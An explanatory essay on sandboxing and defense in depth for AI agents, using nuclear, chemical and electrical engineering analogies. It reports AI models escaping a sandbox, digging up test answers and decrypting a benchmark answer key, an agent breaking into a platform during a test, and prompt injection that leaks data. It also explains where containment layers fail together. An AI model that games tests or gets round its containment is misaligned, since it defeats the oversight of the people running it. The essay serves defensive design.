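# Layered containment and sandboxing of AI systems: design principles and their limits

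## What it means to contain an AI system

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can reach, using barriers that hold regardless of what the system tries to do. Most of these barriers are ordinary computer security tools, such as sandboxes, virtual machines and rules on network traffic, which engineers built for other purposes and have recently put around AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a shell (a computer's command line), a web browser or access to files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows the programmer Simon Willison in defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model chooses an action, a program around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends or a step limit stops it. *Agentic AI Security*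 (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with passive chat models, which answer a prompt with text and leave any action to the reader.

Alignment and supervision aim to prevent the same harm as containment, but neither sets a hard limit. Alignment shapes what a model tends to do, through training and written instructions. Supervision means watching the agent and stopping it when it goes wrong. Pirch and colleagues point out that instructions in a text file guide the model's output without enforcing anything, and later text can override them. Training works better, but some attacks still succeed. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a company account of its own systems, attackers who planted instructions for the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. When supervising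 Claude Code, the company's coding agent, users approved about 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as the requests piled up.

Containment restricts what an AI system can do, regardless of the model's inclinations or whether a supervisor is paying attention. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot send it anywhere. The drawback is that barriers block useful actions as well as harmful ones.

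### A coding agent that needs packages

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a failing test in its software, and the fix requires a package of ready-made code from a public registry. Installing the package means running code written by strangers on a machine the company cares about. Luis Cardoso's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* compares this to malware analysis, where the analyst runs hostile code only on something they can delete.

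A hazard is whatever could cause harm if it got out. Here, the hazard is the actions the agent might take, such as deleting the project, copying login keys or sending private code to an outside server. The agent could do any of these without breaking through any barrier. For example, a program that is allowed to read the keys and use the network can leak them.

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside can reach. Some researchers also use the word for a simulation in which a language model invents the tools' replies. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) distinguishes such simulations from real isolation. Cardoso splits the design of a sandbox into three decisions: the boundary between the code and its host (the machine that runs it), the policy that sets what the code may touch, and the lifecycle that sets what survives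 from one run to the next. For the repair job, the company might choose a virtual machine as the boundary, a policy that opens the project folder and nothing else on the disk, and a lifecycle in which the virtual machine is deleted when the session ends.

Network access is the awkward part of the policy because the install fails without it, but unrestricted access would allow anything the agent can read to be sent out. An egress control is a rule about which outside destinations a contained system may contact. The usual compromise is an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else blocked. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes allowlisting by domain name as the common way to limit an agent's connections. Here, the company would put the registry on the allowlist so that the install can run.

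A permitted destination can give a sandboxed agent access to its own connections. If a permitted package registry is an internal mirror that fetches missing packages from the internet, the agent has an indirect path to the internet. This is transitive reach, or access gained through a permitted service that can itself reach further. Anthropic now regards an allowlist as granting capabilities, since every function on a listed domain becomes usable from inside the sandbox.

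A system's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. In the example, that covers the project folder and whatever the registry connection allows. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage. It says better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing because companies give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

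### Where the enforcing code sits

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and send data over the network. They request these services through system calls. Linux offers roughly 340 of them, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), with tens of millions of lines of code behind them. A flaw in any part of this code that a program can reach may give that program control of the machine. The main types of isolation differ in how much of the code the agent can reach.

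In a process sandbox, the host's own kernel enforces the limits by checking the program's requests against a list of permitted files, connections and system calls. This barely slows the program. The design target of *Sandlock* (2026) is a start in under 10 milliseconds and near-native speed afterwards. The agent also remains useful because it works on the real machine with its usual tools. The weakness is that the filter is part of the kernel it protects. The open-source project gVisor, which offers an alternative, describes a program in such a sandbox as one system call away from compromising the host. Engineers also have to fit the filter to each program, and if an installer needs a broad system call, they have to allow it, which leaves a wide opening.

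A container gives the programs inside it a private view of the machine, with their own process list, file tree and network interfaces, and quotas limit their use of memory and processor time. The programs still share the host's kernel. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* calls the divisions visibility walls for that reason, and gives an example from January 2024, when a flaw in runc, the standard program for starting containers, leaked a handle to the host's file system into the container. The host's files were exposed even though the container's separate view of the files stayed intact. Containers remain popular because they use few resources and run most software unchanged. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), where agents install their own packages during the task, each container took about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak, and 512 running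 at once used 5% of one large server's memory.

A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the agent and the host. The best-known example is gVisor. When a program inside requests its process number, gVisor returns it from its own table without calling the host. When a request does need the host, gVisor makes the call itself, using only about 70 system calls. To escape, an attacker would have to defeat gVisor's kernel and then the host's Linux kernel.

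How much gVisor slows an agent depends on the work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20–40% for sequential file reads. The connection delay is small next to the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that the model takes to respond. gVisor's *Production guide* likewise says that work that relies heavily on files and the network slows down, while pure computation barely does. Package installs rely on both files and the network, so they should slow down too. Agents also can't use Linux features that gVisor's developers have not rewritten, and *Sandlock* names build tools as likely to have problems.

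A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. It is separated from the host by a hypervisor, software that relies on special processor features, so an agent that took over the VM's kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Brooker (2020) gives the traditional view that VMs are more secure than containers but have more overhead. MicroVMs have reduced that overhead by leaving out most of the simulated hardware. Container Journal's *AWS Adds MicroVMs for Containers and Serverless Computing Frameworks* (2018) reported that Firecracker, Amazon's microVM, could start in 125 milliseconds and used little more than 5 MiB of memory. Loading packages and data into a fresh sandbox still takes time, which *Readie* (2026) reduces by using snapshots that already contain them.

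The main drawback of a VM is now often that it makes the system inside less useful. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on 23 tests of whether ordinary tasks still worked inside them. Two sandboxes passed 19 tests each, and the other three passed 12 each. One of the top two was the researchers' own product, and they warn against generalising from the result.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared these types by running the same data-analysis script in several products and counting the distinct kinds of system call that the isolating software made to the host. The container made 62 kinds, gVisor 41 and a Firecracker microVM 13. Because the script was harmless, the counts indicate how much of the host kernel each design uses in normal operation, but they don't show how much of it an attacker could exploit.

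A physically disconnected machine needs no code to block network access because it has no network link. Programs on it run at full speed. The main drawback is reduced usefulness, since someone has to choose packages in advance and carry them across on a drive. The model must also run on the disconnected hardware, because an agent that relies on a company's servers to choose its next action cannot reach them. Anything people carry in or out is also a channel between the machine and the outside.

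### Three sources of danger

Anthropic sorts the causes of harm by who or what starts it. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, either out of malice or because they do not understand the command. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Or an outside attacker may reach the agent through its tools, files or network connections.

An outside attacker typically uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the user types the malicious instructions, from indirect injection, where someone hides them in a web page, a document or a database. An attacker could target the coding agent by hiding instructions in a package's documentation. The same survey cites EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft Copilot in mid-2025, where an infected email could make the assistant send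 out sensitive data without any action by the user.

Model misbehavior is harder to picture because it need not involve hostility. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognized a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. The company believes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but find more unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. It gives no rate for such events, so the examples show that they occur but give little indication of how often.

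All of these causes result in the same system calls and network requests, so one barrier can guard against all of them. A careless user hits a weak point in the barrier by accident, while an attacker looks for one, as may a model whose task is blocked.

### Different boxes for training, testing and use

Much agent training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. This requires many sandboxes that run side by side and reset quickly, and Cardoso notes that snapshots are useful here. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* adds that the machines running the work may be untrusted, so the isolation has to protect the work from the machine as well as the machine from the work. If a hole in the sandbox helps the model score better, training can also strengthen the habit of using it.

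Different tests of AI systems need different kinds of isolation. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that testers can hardly predict which tools a model will need, how capable it will be or whether it will pursue misaligned goals. Its protocol therefore grades isolation separately for the model's tools, the host and the network, so a tester can allow a web connection while hardening the host. The program that runs the test stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. For high-risk tests, the toolkit provides full virtual machines. Some of the institute's tests measure whether an agent can escape from a sandbox, which makes a secure outer barrier essential.

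Capability tests often run with safeguards other than the sandbox switched off. These tests aim to measure the most a model can do, and trained refusals or output filters would hide some of that ability. Switching them off leaves the sandbox as the only protection where there would otherwise be several. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability.

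In a product, the other safeguards are on, but the AI system needs access to the user's real files and accounts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes some coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox and others that offer graded permission modes, from full autonomy to approval of every action. On developers' own laptops, the makers of coding agents mostly use process sandboxes. According to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, the main worry there is that a helpful but confused agent will read the wrong file, and an attack on the kernel is a much smaller concern.

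### From confined programs to agents

The idea of containment is older than AI agents. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to keep a program from leaking the data its user entrusts to it. In the 2000s and 2010s, writers on future AI debated whether a machine far more intelligent than people could hack or talk its way out of an "AI box", an imagined prison built to hold it. Many of them pictured a system that only answered questions, which would lose little usefulness if it were isolated.

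Cloud companies needed to run code from many customers on the same hardware, and Amazon built Firecracker for that purpose. When language models began to write and run programs, engineers contained them in sandboxes made for customers' code. Earlier debates about containment imagined an AI with hardly any access to the outside world. A coding agent is of little use without a shell, files and some way to fetch packages, so its sandbox has to allow some access.

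Engineers call each protective measure that stops or weakens a hazard a layer, or barrier. Defense in depth is the use of several layers so that safety survives the failure of any one. To size a physical barrier, engineers estimate the load, which is the demand placed on it, and make the barrier stronger than the load requires. The extra strength is the margin. This method works because engineers can know the load in advance, at least roughly. Snow on a roof may exceed the estimate, but it does not shift towards the weakest beam. An agent can try a second route when the first one fails, and its next version may be more capable than the one the barrier was designed for. It is therefore unclear how much of what engineers know about stacking, ordering and sizing barriers still holds when the load is an agent.

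## Barriers in series and the assumption of independence

Defense in depth was a military idea before engineers adopted it. *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces it to the First World War, when the French and German armies stopped relying on a single front line and dug deep systems of connected trenches. Engineers at Hanford, the site in Washington State where the United States made plutonium during the Second World War, later spoke of "lines of defense" around their reactors. These included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared at Hanford in 1958. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

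Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) reviewed six decades of NRC documents in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* and found that writers defined the term differently to suit their purposes. In their simplest example, a ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however much effort goes into that one engine. Using different types of engine makes a total loss of power even less likely.

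### Barriers and levels in a reactor

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, distinguishes physical barriers from levels of defense. A water-cooled reactor typically has four barriers that confine its radioactive material. The solid fuel holds most of the material, and metal cladding encloses the fuel. The vessel and pipes of the coolant system surround the cladding, and the containment building surrounds the other three barriers.

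Overheating or high pressure can break the barriers from the inside, so the five levels of defense protect them. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. The last column of the table below gives loose counterparts for the coding agent from the previous section.

| Level | Purpose | Means in a reactor | Rough counterpart for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction | A narrow task and few tools |
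| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control and surveillance systems | Monitoring and step limits |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Sandbox boundary and egress control |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Accident management | Disconnecting the host, revoking keys |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Off-site emergency response | Warning outside parties, replacing leaked keys |

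The IAEA puts prevention first because a plant behaves most predictably in its normal state, while later measures have to work in conditions that engineers understand less well. It also says that a reactor must not run at power with one element of its defense missing, even if the others are still in place. An AI laboratory that switches off a model's trained refusals for a capability test, without adding another safeguard, is relying on the remaining defenses in the way the IAEA rules out.

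The scheme depends on the levels being independent, so that a failure at one level does not weaken the next. Fires, floods and earthquakes are the standard threats to independence, since any of them can both cause an accident and disable the equipment for handling it. Drouin's *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* uses water pumps to distinguish three design principles. Redundancy means having several pumps. Independence means giving them separate pipes and separate rooms, so that one fire cannot stop them all. Diversity means driving some with electric motors and others with steam, so that a power cut or a design flaw in the motors leaves some pumps running.

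Some parts of a reactor have no independent backup. If the steel pressure vessel burst suddenly, no later level of protection could be relied on to control the accident. The IAEA therefore calls for extra effort on the vessel itself, through the choice of materials, wider margins and regular inspection.

### Layer of protection analysis

In the 1990s, chemical companies developed a simple calculation for deciding how many layers a hazard needs. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), layer of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with one accident scenario and the event that would set it off, such as a stuck gauge on a fuel tank. The analyst estimates how often that event happens and how likely each layer is to fail when needed. The accident frequency is the product of these numbers:

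accident frequency = initiating frequency × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the layers' probabilities of failure on demand. Suppose the gauge sticks during filling once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm that calls an operator fails one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If that is still too often, the company adds a layer. The estimates are meant to be accurate only to the nearest power of ten. Multiplying the probabilities in a different order gives the same product, but rearranging the layers can change the probabilities themselves.

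The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, so LOPA has rules about which layers an analyst may count. The AIChE defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario regardless of the initiating event or what any other layer does. It lists seven core attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. The last two address tampering and unreviewed changes. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, explains that functionality includes acting in time and working even when other layers have already failed.

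These tests exclude some measures that people commonly list as safeguards for AI agents. If the initiating event is a model deciding to send private code to an outside server, a written instruction forbidding it does not count, because the instruction works only through the same model. A second copy of the model that reviews each command is doubtful, since text that misleads one copy may mislead the other. An egress control outside the sandbox does count, provided the agent cannot change it and the outside server is not on its allowlist.

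Analysts often misjudge independence even for fuel tanks. After an overflowing petrol tank caused a large explosion at England's Buncefield depot in 2005, storage companies submitted LOPA studies of their own sites to Britain's safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these in detail. Some handled dependencies between initiating events and layers inconsistently. Others split an initiating event into several human errors and multiplied their probabilities as if the errors were independent, which could have made the estimated accident frequency unrealistically low. Most did not test how sensitive their results were to uncertain inputs.

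At one site in the review, operators watched gauges, and a high-level alarm independent of those gauges was wired to the control room and the jetty. Both led to a manual shutdown in which staff had to contact the ship and close valves, so a breakdown in communication could defeat both. The reviewers worked only from documents the companies supplied, so they could not tell how the sites performed in practice.

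### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each layer is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use this model to show how much the protection from multiple layers depends on whether their holes are in the same places.

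Ten layers that each fail one time in ten can be much safer or less safe than a single layer that fails one time in a hundred, depending on how correlated their failures are. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion, which is 100 million times less often than the single layer fails. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each layer fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as the single layer.

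Real layers fall somewhere in between, and reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate where. The model splits each layer's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β, the common-cause share, comes from events that knock out every layer at once. The rest comes from failures that affect one layer at a time. For n similar layers, the probability that all fail is approximately:

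βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If two layers each fail one time in a hundred, and 10% of those failures come from a common cause that makes both fail, the probability of both failing from the common cause is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each layer also fails independently with probability 0.009, so the probability of both doing so at once is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if all failures were independent.

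| Number of layers | Independent | 1% common-cause share | 10% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

A third layer barely helps in the last column because common-cause failures already make up almost all of the remaining risk, and adding similar layers cannot reduce them. Halving the common-cause share to 5% would lower the probability that two layers both fail to about 0.0006, which is lower than for ten layers with the original share. Even with a 1% share, three layers are a hundred times more likely to fail together than they would be if their failures were independent.

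β is hard to estimate. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, describe a huge literature on common-mode faults and beta factors in hardware, where engineers have long records of pump and valve failures. The IAEA lists both common-cause effects and software reliability as hard to measure with probability methods. The 10% here is therefore an illustration, and the true share for a particular sandbox could be much higher or lower.

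Layers can also fail together even when they share no parts. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to stop, and each of two layers misses 10% of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 1% of all attacks, so if their failures were independent, both would miss one attack in 10,000. But the same attacks are hard for both layers. If the layers fail independently on those hard attacks, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them, or one in 1,000 of all attacks, which is ten times the predicted rate.

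Littlewood and Strigini (2004) conclude in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that claims of independent failure are rarely, if ever, correct. In mathematical models of software failure, merely receiving the same inputs makes two programs' failures positively correlated. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs' failures were quite strongly correlated, although a combination of programs was still much more reliable on average than a single one.

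### What sandbox layers have in common

Suppose the company runs its repair job in an ordinary container and adds a filter on system calls, a read-only view of most of the disk and a firewall rule on the same machine. The host's kernel enforces all four layers, so one serious kernel flaw within the agent's reach could remove them all. Putting the job in a virtual machine and moving the firewall to separate hardware would remove most of this shared dependence on the kernel.

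Layers that run on different machines can still fail together if they share credentials. Anyone holding a key that controls the company's cloud account can open the firewall, switch off logging and start a new machine with no sandbox. Layers can also fail together if one person sets all their rules, because that person can make the same mistake in each layer and an attacker has only one person to deceive. Companies often generate the settings for disk access, network access and user permissions from one template, so an error in the template appears in every sandbox made from it.

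A shared supplier is easy to overlook because its products look separate. If one security company provides both the monitoring program and the firewall, a single bad update can break both. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, cite the CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty security software update disabled Windows computers around the world, as a reason to include update systems in any assessment of AI risk. Shared services can also create dependence between barriers, as a package service at OpenAI did in 2026.

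Layers that share no equipment may still rely on the same people to respond. Gregoire argues in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the fences and barriers around a nuclear site are not independent, because they only detect or delay an intruder and something else has to respond. Sandbox logs and alerts also depend on a response, so they all fail at once if nobody is on duty at night.

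Some sharing between layers is unavoidable. A company with one cloud account cannot easily get a second, and most of its machines will use the same processors. The closest engineering precedent is the pressure vessel. A shared part that cannot have a backup should get the strictest design and the most inspection, and the company should not count the layers that depend on it as separate.

### Overlap among alignment techniques

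Dung and Mai applied the same reasoning to alignment. They asked whether each of seven techniques for making models behave safely would still work under seven conditions. These conditions include sudden jumps in AI capability, models that pretend to be aligned early in training, collusion between AI systems, cases where judging an answer is no easier than producing it, and cases where safe behavior in training fails to carry over to new situations.

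Dung and Mai found the most overlap among the techniques that are cheapest to use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and a variant uses another AI's ratings. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three techniques vulnerable to the same five conditions, largely because they fit into the same standard training process. The two that involve a second AI are also vulnerable to collusion between the AIs. Combining the three would therefore give much less protection than three independent techniques would.

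The techniques with fewer shared weaknesses sacrifice more capability. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, avoids most of the problems but would probably be less capable than its competitors, which would give developers a strong reason not to use it. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two methods that sacrifice less. In AI debate, models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. The two methods have mostly different weaknesses, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

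Dung and Mai describe their theoretical analysis as exploratory. They judged each technique by reasoning from earlier research and did not measure how often any of the techniques fail together. Their text and summary table disagree in places. For example, the table marks iterated amplification, in which a person breaks tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

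The analysis also leaves out sandboxes and monitoring. A sandbox should keep working under most of the seven conditions, which is a good reason to pair containment with alignment. The main exception is a jump in capability, because a much more capable model may both stop behaving as it was trained to and be better at finding holes in the sandbox.

Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2024 that none of the corporate or national safety frameworks they had examined mentioned diversity or defense in depth. In 2025, Dung and Mai cited Google DeepMind and OpenAI as endorsing defense in depth, although a company can endorse the principle without checking that its layers are independent.

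### The case against another layer

Each new layer adds parts that can fail or interfere with the others, which makes the system harder to check. A layer may also create a secondary hazard, a new danger caused by the protection itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. Engineers who add one also have to consider what would happen if it failed. In a sandbox, a monitoring program that can read everything gives an attacker another program to take over.

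The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that more guards could reduce security in three ways. The first is common-mode error, where an added protection can defeat the rest. For example, an extra guard is one more person with keys who might help a thief. The second is social shirking, where each guard relies on the others to stay alert. The third is overcompensation, where people take greater risks because they feel safer.

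All three have plausible counterparts in software. The monitoring program with access to everything resembles the guard with keys. A developer may approve an agent's command without reading it, on the assumption that the sandbox will stop anything serious, while the sandbox's designer assumes the developer is reading each command. A company that trusts its barriers may also give its agents wider access.

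Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas by adding guards to a simulated security system. Common-mode error could make the system less secure, and shirking made it less efficient and worsened the common-mode problem. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show that these effects follow from certain assumptions, but not how often they occur at real sites. Sagan also accepts that his argument does not prove extra guards are useless, only that their number needs careful thought.

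Extra layers also divert effort from strengthening any single barrier. A team with a fixed budget can build several modest barriers or one very strong one, and a sufficiently skilled attacker may get through any number of modest ones with little extra difficulty. For example, running many consumer antivirus programs would not stop a government's hackers from exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

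Proponents usually reply that defense in depth was never an excuse for weak barriers. Even an excellent barrier may have a hole its builders do not know about, so it needs another behind it. An early layer can also slow an attacker or raise an alarm. This fairly describes how safety engineers use the idea, but it does not settle how to spend a limited budget.

The beta-factor model helps with that choice. If the team has one layer that fails one time in a hundred, it could reduce that layer's failure probability to 0.001 or add a second layer like the first. When common causes account for 10% of each layer's failures, the two options are almost equal, because the pair fails with probability 0.00108. When the share is 1%, the pair is about five times less likely to fail than the single improved layer. If the share is well above 10%, the money is better spent on improving the first layer.

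Several moderately reliable layers are also easier to test than one highly reliable layer. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that a layer fails less than one time in a hundred, but claiming less than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. The IAEA similarly notes that independent levels in a reactor allow each component to have a moderate reliability target that engineers can check against experience. This advantage depends on showing that the layers are independent, which testing each layer on its own cannot do.

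### Attackers and chance

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program that fails on a certain input will fail every time the same conditions recur, until someone fixes the fault. A 1% failure probability for a sandbox therefore describes the owner's uncertainty about whether it has an exploitable flaw and whether anyone will find it. It doesn't give each escape attempt a separate one-in-a-hundred chance, as it would for a valve that fails more or less at random.

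Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to security even though attacks are deliberate, which some security specialists take as a reason to reject it. Attackers know what they intend to do but are uncertain about the system, and the system's owner is uncertain about the attackers. Probability is a way of reasoning about both kinds of uncertainty, even where the numbers are rough. Littlewood and Strigini accept, however, that an estimate of how long a system is likely to hold, based on the period before anyone finds a hole, no longer applies once someone does, because intruders may then use the hole intensively until someone closes it.

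A deliberate attacker can also change which failures coincide. In the earlier example, one attack in ten was hard to stop, and two layers failed together one time in 1,000. If an attacker can recognize the hard attacks and uses only those, the layers fail together one time in 100, even though they are as strong as before. An attacker who knows of an unrelated flaw in each layer can also exploit both together, although the two failures might never have coincided by chance. A study of how often layers fail together in ordinary use can miss this danger completely.

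Identical layers offer the least protection, since whoever can defeat one can defeat the next in the same way. Different designs do better, and Littlewood and Strigini describe two ways of choosing them. Forced diversity requires builders to use different methods in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Tailored diversity makes each layer especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. In principle, tailored layers can fail together less often than independent layers would, because one can hold in exactly the cases where another fails. One experiment on methods for finding software faults achieved a better-than-independent result, but Littlewood and Strigini expect that some threats will usually get through every layer.

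For the coding agent, tailoring would mean asking what a virtual machine leaves exposed. A virtual machine protects well against attacks on the host's kernel, but it does not stop the agent from sending the project's code to a destination on the allowlist. A second virtual machine around the first would have the same gap. A proxy that inspects outgoing traffic, or a rule that keeps passwords out of the sandbox, would cover some of what the virtual machine misses.

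## When the order of the layers matters

Layer of protection analysis multiplies failure probabilities, and a product comes out the same in any order. The simplest radiation shields behave the same way. Gamma rays and X-rays are high-energy light, and a shield of thickness x lets through a fraction e^(−μx) of them, where μ is the attenuation coefficient, a measure of how strongly the material absorbs. For two shields in a row, the intensity that gets through is:

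I = I₀ exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂))

Here I₀ is the intensity without any shielding. The two terms in the exponent add, so swapping the shields doesn't change the resulting intensity. Iowa State University's *Radiation for Radionuclide Users* gives the example of radioactive iodine producing a dose rate of 20 millirem per hour. One centimeter of lead (μ = 2.31 per cm) cuts this to about 2, and one centimeter of lucite, a clear plastic (μ = 0.12 per cm), cuts it to only about 18. Using both would leave roughly 1.8, whichever is nearer the source.

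Lead and lucite act here as absorbers, layers that stop part of a hazard and let the rest through. The formula works because what gets through is still the same kind of radiation. Order matters when a layer changes what passes through it or creates a secondary hazard.

### Shields that produce radiation

Beta particles are fast electrons. Unlike gamma rays, they have a limited range, so a thick enough shield stops all of them. As they slow down inside the shield, they give off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, and heavy elements produce far more of it than light ones. According to Iowa State University, lead can turn as much as 8% of the energy of fairly energetic beta particles into X-rays, while lucite turns less than 1%.

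Course slides from the University of Illinois put a light material such as plastic first, thick enough to stop every beta particle, and a heavy material such as lead outside it to weaken the X-rays produced as the particles stop. With the lead first, the shield would produce many more X-rays, and most of those that escaped the lead would pass through the plastic. The Defense Centers for Public Health's *Health Physics* warns against using lead alone to shield against charged particles, but says that plastic alone may be enough for small or weak sources.

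Shielding against neutrons takes a longer sequence. *Shielding Materials*, a training text on nuclear power, describes slowing the fast neutrons first, then absorbing the slow ones, and also dealing with gamma rays, including those the shield itself produces. Hydrogen slows neutrons best because its nucleus has almost the same mass as a neutron. According to Fermilab's *Shielding Materials and Neutron Energy Spectra*, a neutron can lose at most 4A/(1 + A)² of its energy in one elastic collision with a nucleus, where A is the mass of the nucleus relative to the neutron. That is nearly 100% for hydrogen, 28% for carbon and about 7% for iron.

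Capturing the slow neutrons creates the secondary hazard. When hydrogen captures one, it releases a gamma ray of 2.2 million electronvolts (MeV), which is hard to stop. Boron-10 is more than 10,000 times as likely as hydrogen to capture a slow neutron, and it usually releases a gamma ray of only 0.48 MeV. *Plant Materials*, from the same training series, describes adding boron to concrete for this reason. A builder can reduce a secondary hazard by choosing a better material, as well as by putting another layer behind it.

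A radiation measurement at Fermilab shows how much the choice of the next layer can matter. Iron slows fast neutrons well until they reach about 0.85 MeV, where its main way of slowing them stops working. Neutrons then build up just below that energy, close to the point where they do the most biological damage for a given dose. At one beam absorber shielded with iron, staff added about 91 cm of concrete outside the iron. Based on simple attenuation, the dose rate should have fallen by a factor of about 10, but it fell by a factor of more than 40 because hydrogen in the concrete slowed the neutrons that passed through the iron well. If the concrete had been inside and the iron outside, fast neutrons that crossed the concrete would have built up in the iron, with no further layer to slow them.

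No material suits every hazard. Fermilab recommends making the parts that a beam strikes from light elements at electron accelerators, to limit X-rays, and from heavy elements at proton accelerators, to limit neutrons. Uranium is excellent against gamma rays because it is dense, but it is a poor choice where there are many fast neutrons, which split its nuclei.

### Surge protectors and fuses

A surge protector diverts current away from equipment once the voltage passes a threshold called the clamping voltage. Many buildings have a large protector, called an arrester, where the power line enters and small ones, called suppressors, near sensitive equipment. Engineers call an arrester and a suppressor coordinated if the one that can handle more energy receives more of the surge's energy.

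Lai and Martzloff (1993), in *Coordinating Cascaded Surge Protection Devices*, tested a 250-volt arrester and a 130-volt suppressor on the same line, 10 meters apart. With a short, strong surge, the arrester took 33.8 joules and the suppressor 11.1, as intended. With a long, weaker surge and the same setup, the arrester took 0.05 joules and the suppressor 64.4.

The difference comes from the wire between the two devices. While the current rises quickly, the wire's inductance adds enough voltage at the arrester to push it over its threshold. But most of the long surge's energy arrives in its slowly fading tail, when the wire adds almost no voltage. The suppressor then holds the whole line below the arrester's threshold, so the arrester barely conducts and the suppressor takes most of the energy, even though the surge reaches the arrester first.

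Designers chose this arrangement because some power companies wanted an arrester that could survive twice the normal voltage, which can occur when a shared wire fails, while customers wanted the lowest possible threshold for their electronics. Martzloff and Lai (1991), in *Cascading Surge-Protective Devices*, also blame an international standard whose diagram showed surge voltages falling in steps inside a building. They propose an outer threshold no higher than the inner one, or at least not much higher.

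Even that order can be hard to keep. Thresholds vary by about 10% between devices of the same model, so a 130-volt arrester might act at 143 volts and a 150-volt suppressor at 135, which reverses the order. A customer can also defeat a well-designed pair by plugging in another suppressor with a very low threshold. Lai and Martzloff acknowledge that millions of small suppressors were already in use with only occasional reports of trouble. How much the problem matters depends on how often long surges occur, and they call for better statistics on their frequency.

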